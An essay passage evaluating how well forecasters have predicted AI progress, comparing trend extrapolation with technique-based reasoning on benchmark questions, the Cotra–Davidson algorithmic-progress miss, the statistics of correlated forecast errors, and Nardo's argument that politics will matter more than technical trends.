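On the machine learning problems, the people who relied most on past rates of improvement tended to forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was 1.13. Those who forecast higher scores tended to base them on AI techniques, arguing for example that reasoning models suited the tasks. On the cybersecurity test, many people's forecasts were too low because they focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. On SWE-Bench Verified, arguments about reasoning models again led to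 forecasts that were too high. All three cases favour extending past trends, but the evidence is limited. The 1.13 comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks another model might have scored higher, which would have favoured the higher forecasts.

The 2022 tournament is weaker support than it seems for predicting AI progress by extending current trends. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that did this, but most of the questions weren't about AI. The formula did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that predicted no change did as well as the individuals, but it would have failed badly on AI benchmarks.

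Trend forecasters can also pick the wrong trend. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each built a model of when AI would transform the economy by extending trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Alexander says they got the growth in spending and in computing power per dollar nearly right. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the expected rate and 243-fold at the actual one. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a study of one image recognition task, because nobody had yet measured progress in language models well.

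Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which people often cite as a success for trend extrapolation, also drew on reasoning about technique. Three years before the first reasoning models, he worked out what developers would probably do with language models once they were good enough, including having them reason in writing. He was considering new uses of the leading technique, not its replacement.

The choice of questions helps trend forecasters as well. People write benchmarks to be just beyond the reach of current models, since developers learn little from a test that models already pass or can't begin to pass. Once a benchmark becomes popular, companies train their models for that kind of problem, so scores should rise quickly even if AI in general improves moderately. Forecasters who know this will do well on benchmark questions without knowing much about the rest of the economy, as the tournament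 for Open Philanthropy suggests.

The forecasts also come from a single period. Nearly all of those that anyone has scored carefully came due between 2022 and 2026, when progress was fast and then sped up. Anyone who always expects rapid progress would have looked skilled in those years. Adding questions helps less than it might seem, because the errors go together. If a forecaster's errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the questions give as much information about her overall bias as

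n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth 1.9, and a thousand would be worth only 2. The scores since 2022 are good evidence that people underestimated AI in these particular years. They are weak evidence about who will be right in the next few, especially if progress slows.

Even so, the record supports using trends as a starting point for predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. The forecasters who best predicted FrontierMath scores started from the latest score and expected improvement to continue. Those who did worst seem to have guessed that hard problems would take a long time, rather than relying on a theory about which technique would succeed.

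### Nardo's objection

In December 2026, Nardo argued that this kind of success will soon matter less. Forecasters built their reputations by believing log-scale graphs that others found absurd, at a time when AI's course depended mainly on technical progress. According to Nardo, what happens next will depend more on politics, international relations, the economy and culture, and no graph shows how voters will react to job losses or whether China and the United States will negotiate.

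The two scenarios fit this argument well. Most of Kokotajlo's technical claims from 2021 held up, but most of his cultural ones didn't. *AI 2027* has China merging its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but Chinese laboratories still compete with one another. Its writers say their largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would be in public opinion, as the AI Digest respondents also did. However, both scenarios have the same main author, so they are hardly separate tests, and Kokotajlo may simply be better at predicting technology than politics.

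Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is vaguer than the 2021 scenario, although a team spent months on it and forecast only two years ahead. Politics may be part of the reason, but *AI 2027* also describes AI taking over AI research, which has no precedent to extrapolate from.

Politics affects the pace of AI progress only if governments or companies act to slow it down or speed it up. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues announced that their forecasts now deliberately leave out such action and assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of this kind can be correct about what is feasible and still give the wrong year if a government restricts training or a conflict over Taiwan interrupts the supply of chips.

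Nardo may be too generous about the technical forecasts. The forecasters with perhaps the best record on AI capabilities put the chance of the speed-up that METR estimated three months later at less than 4 percent. They had plenty of data on AI progress when people do the research, but almost none from periods when AI does much of it.
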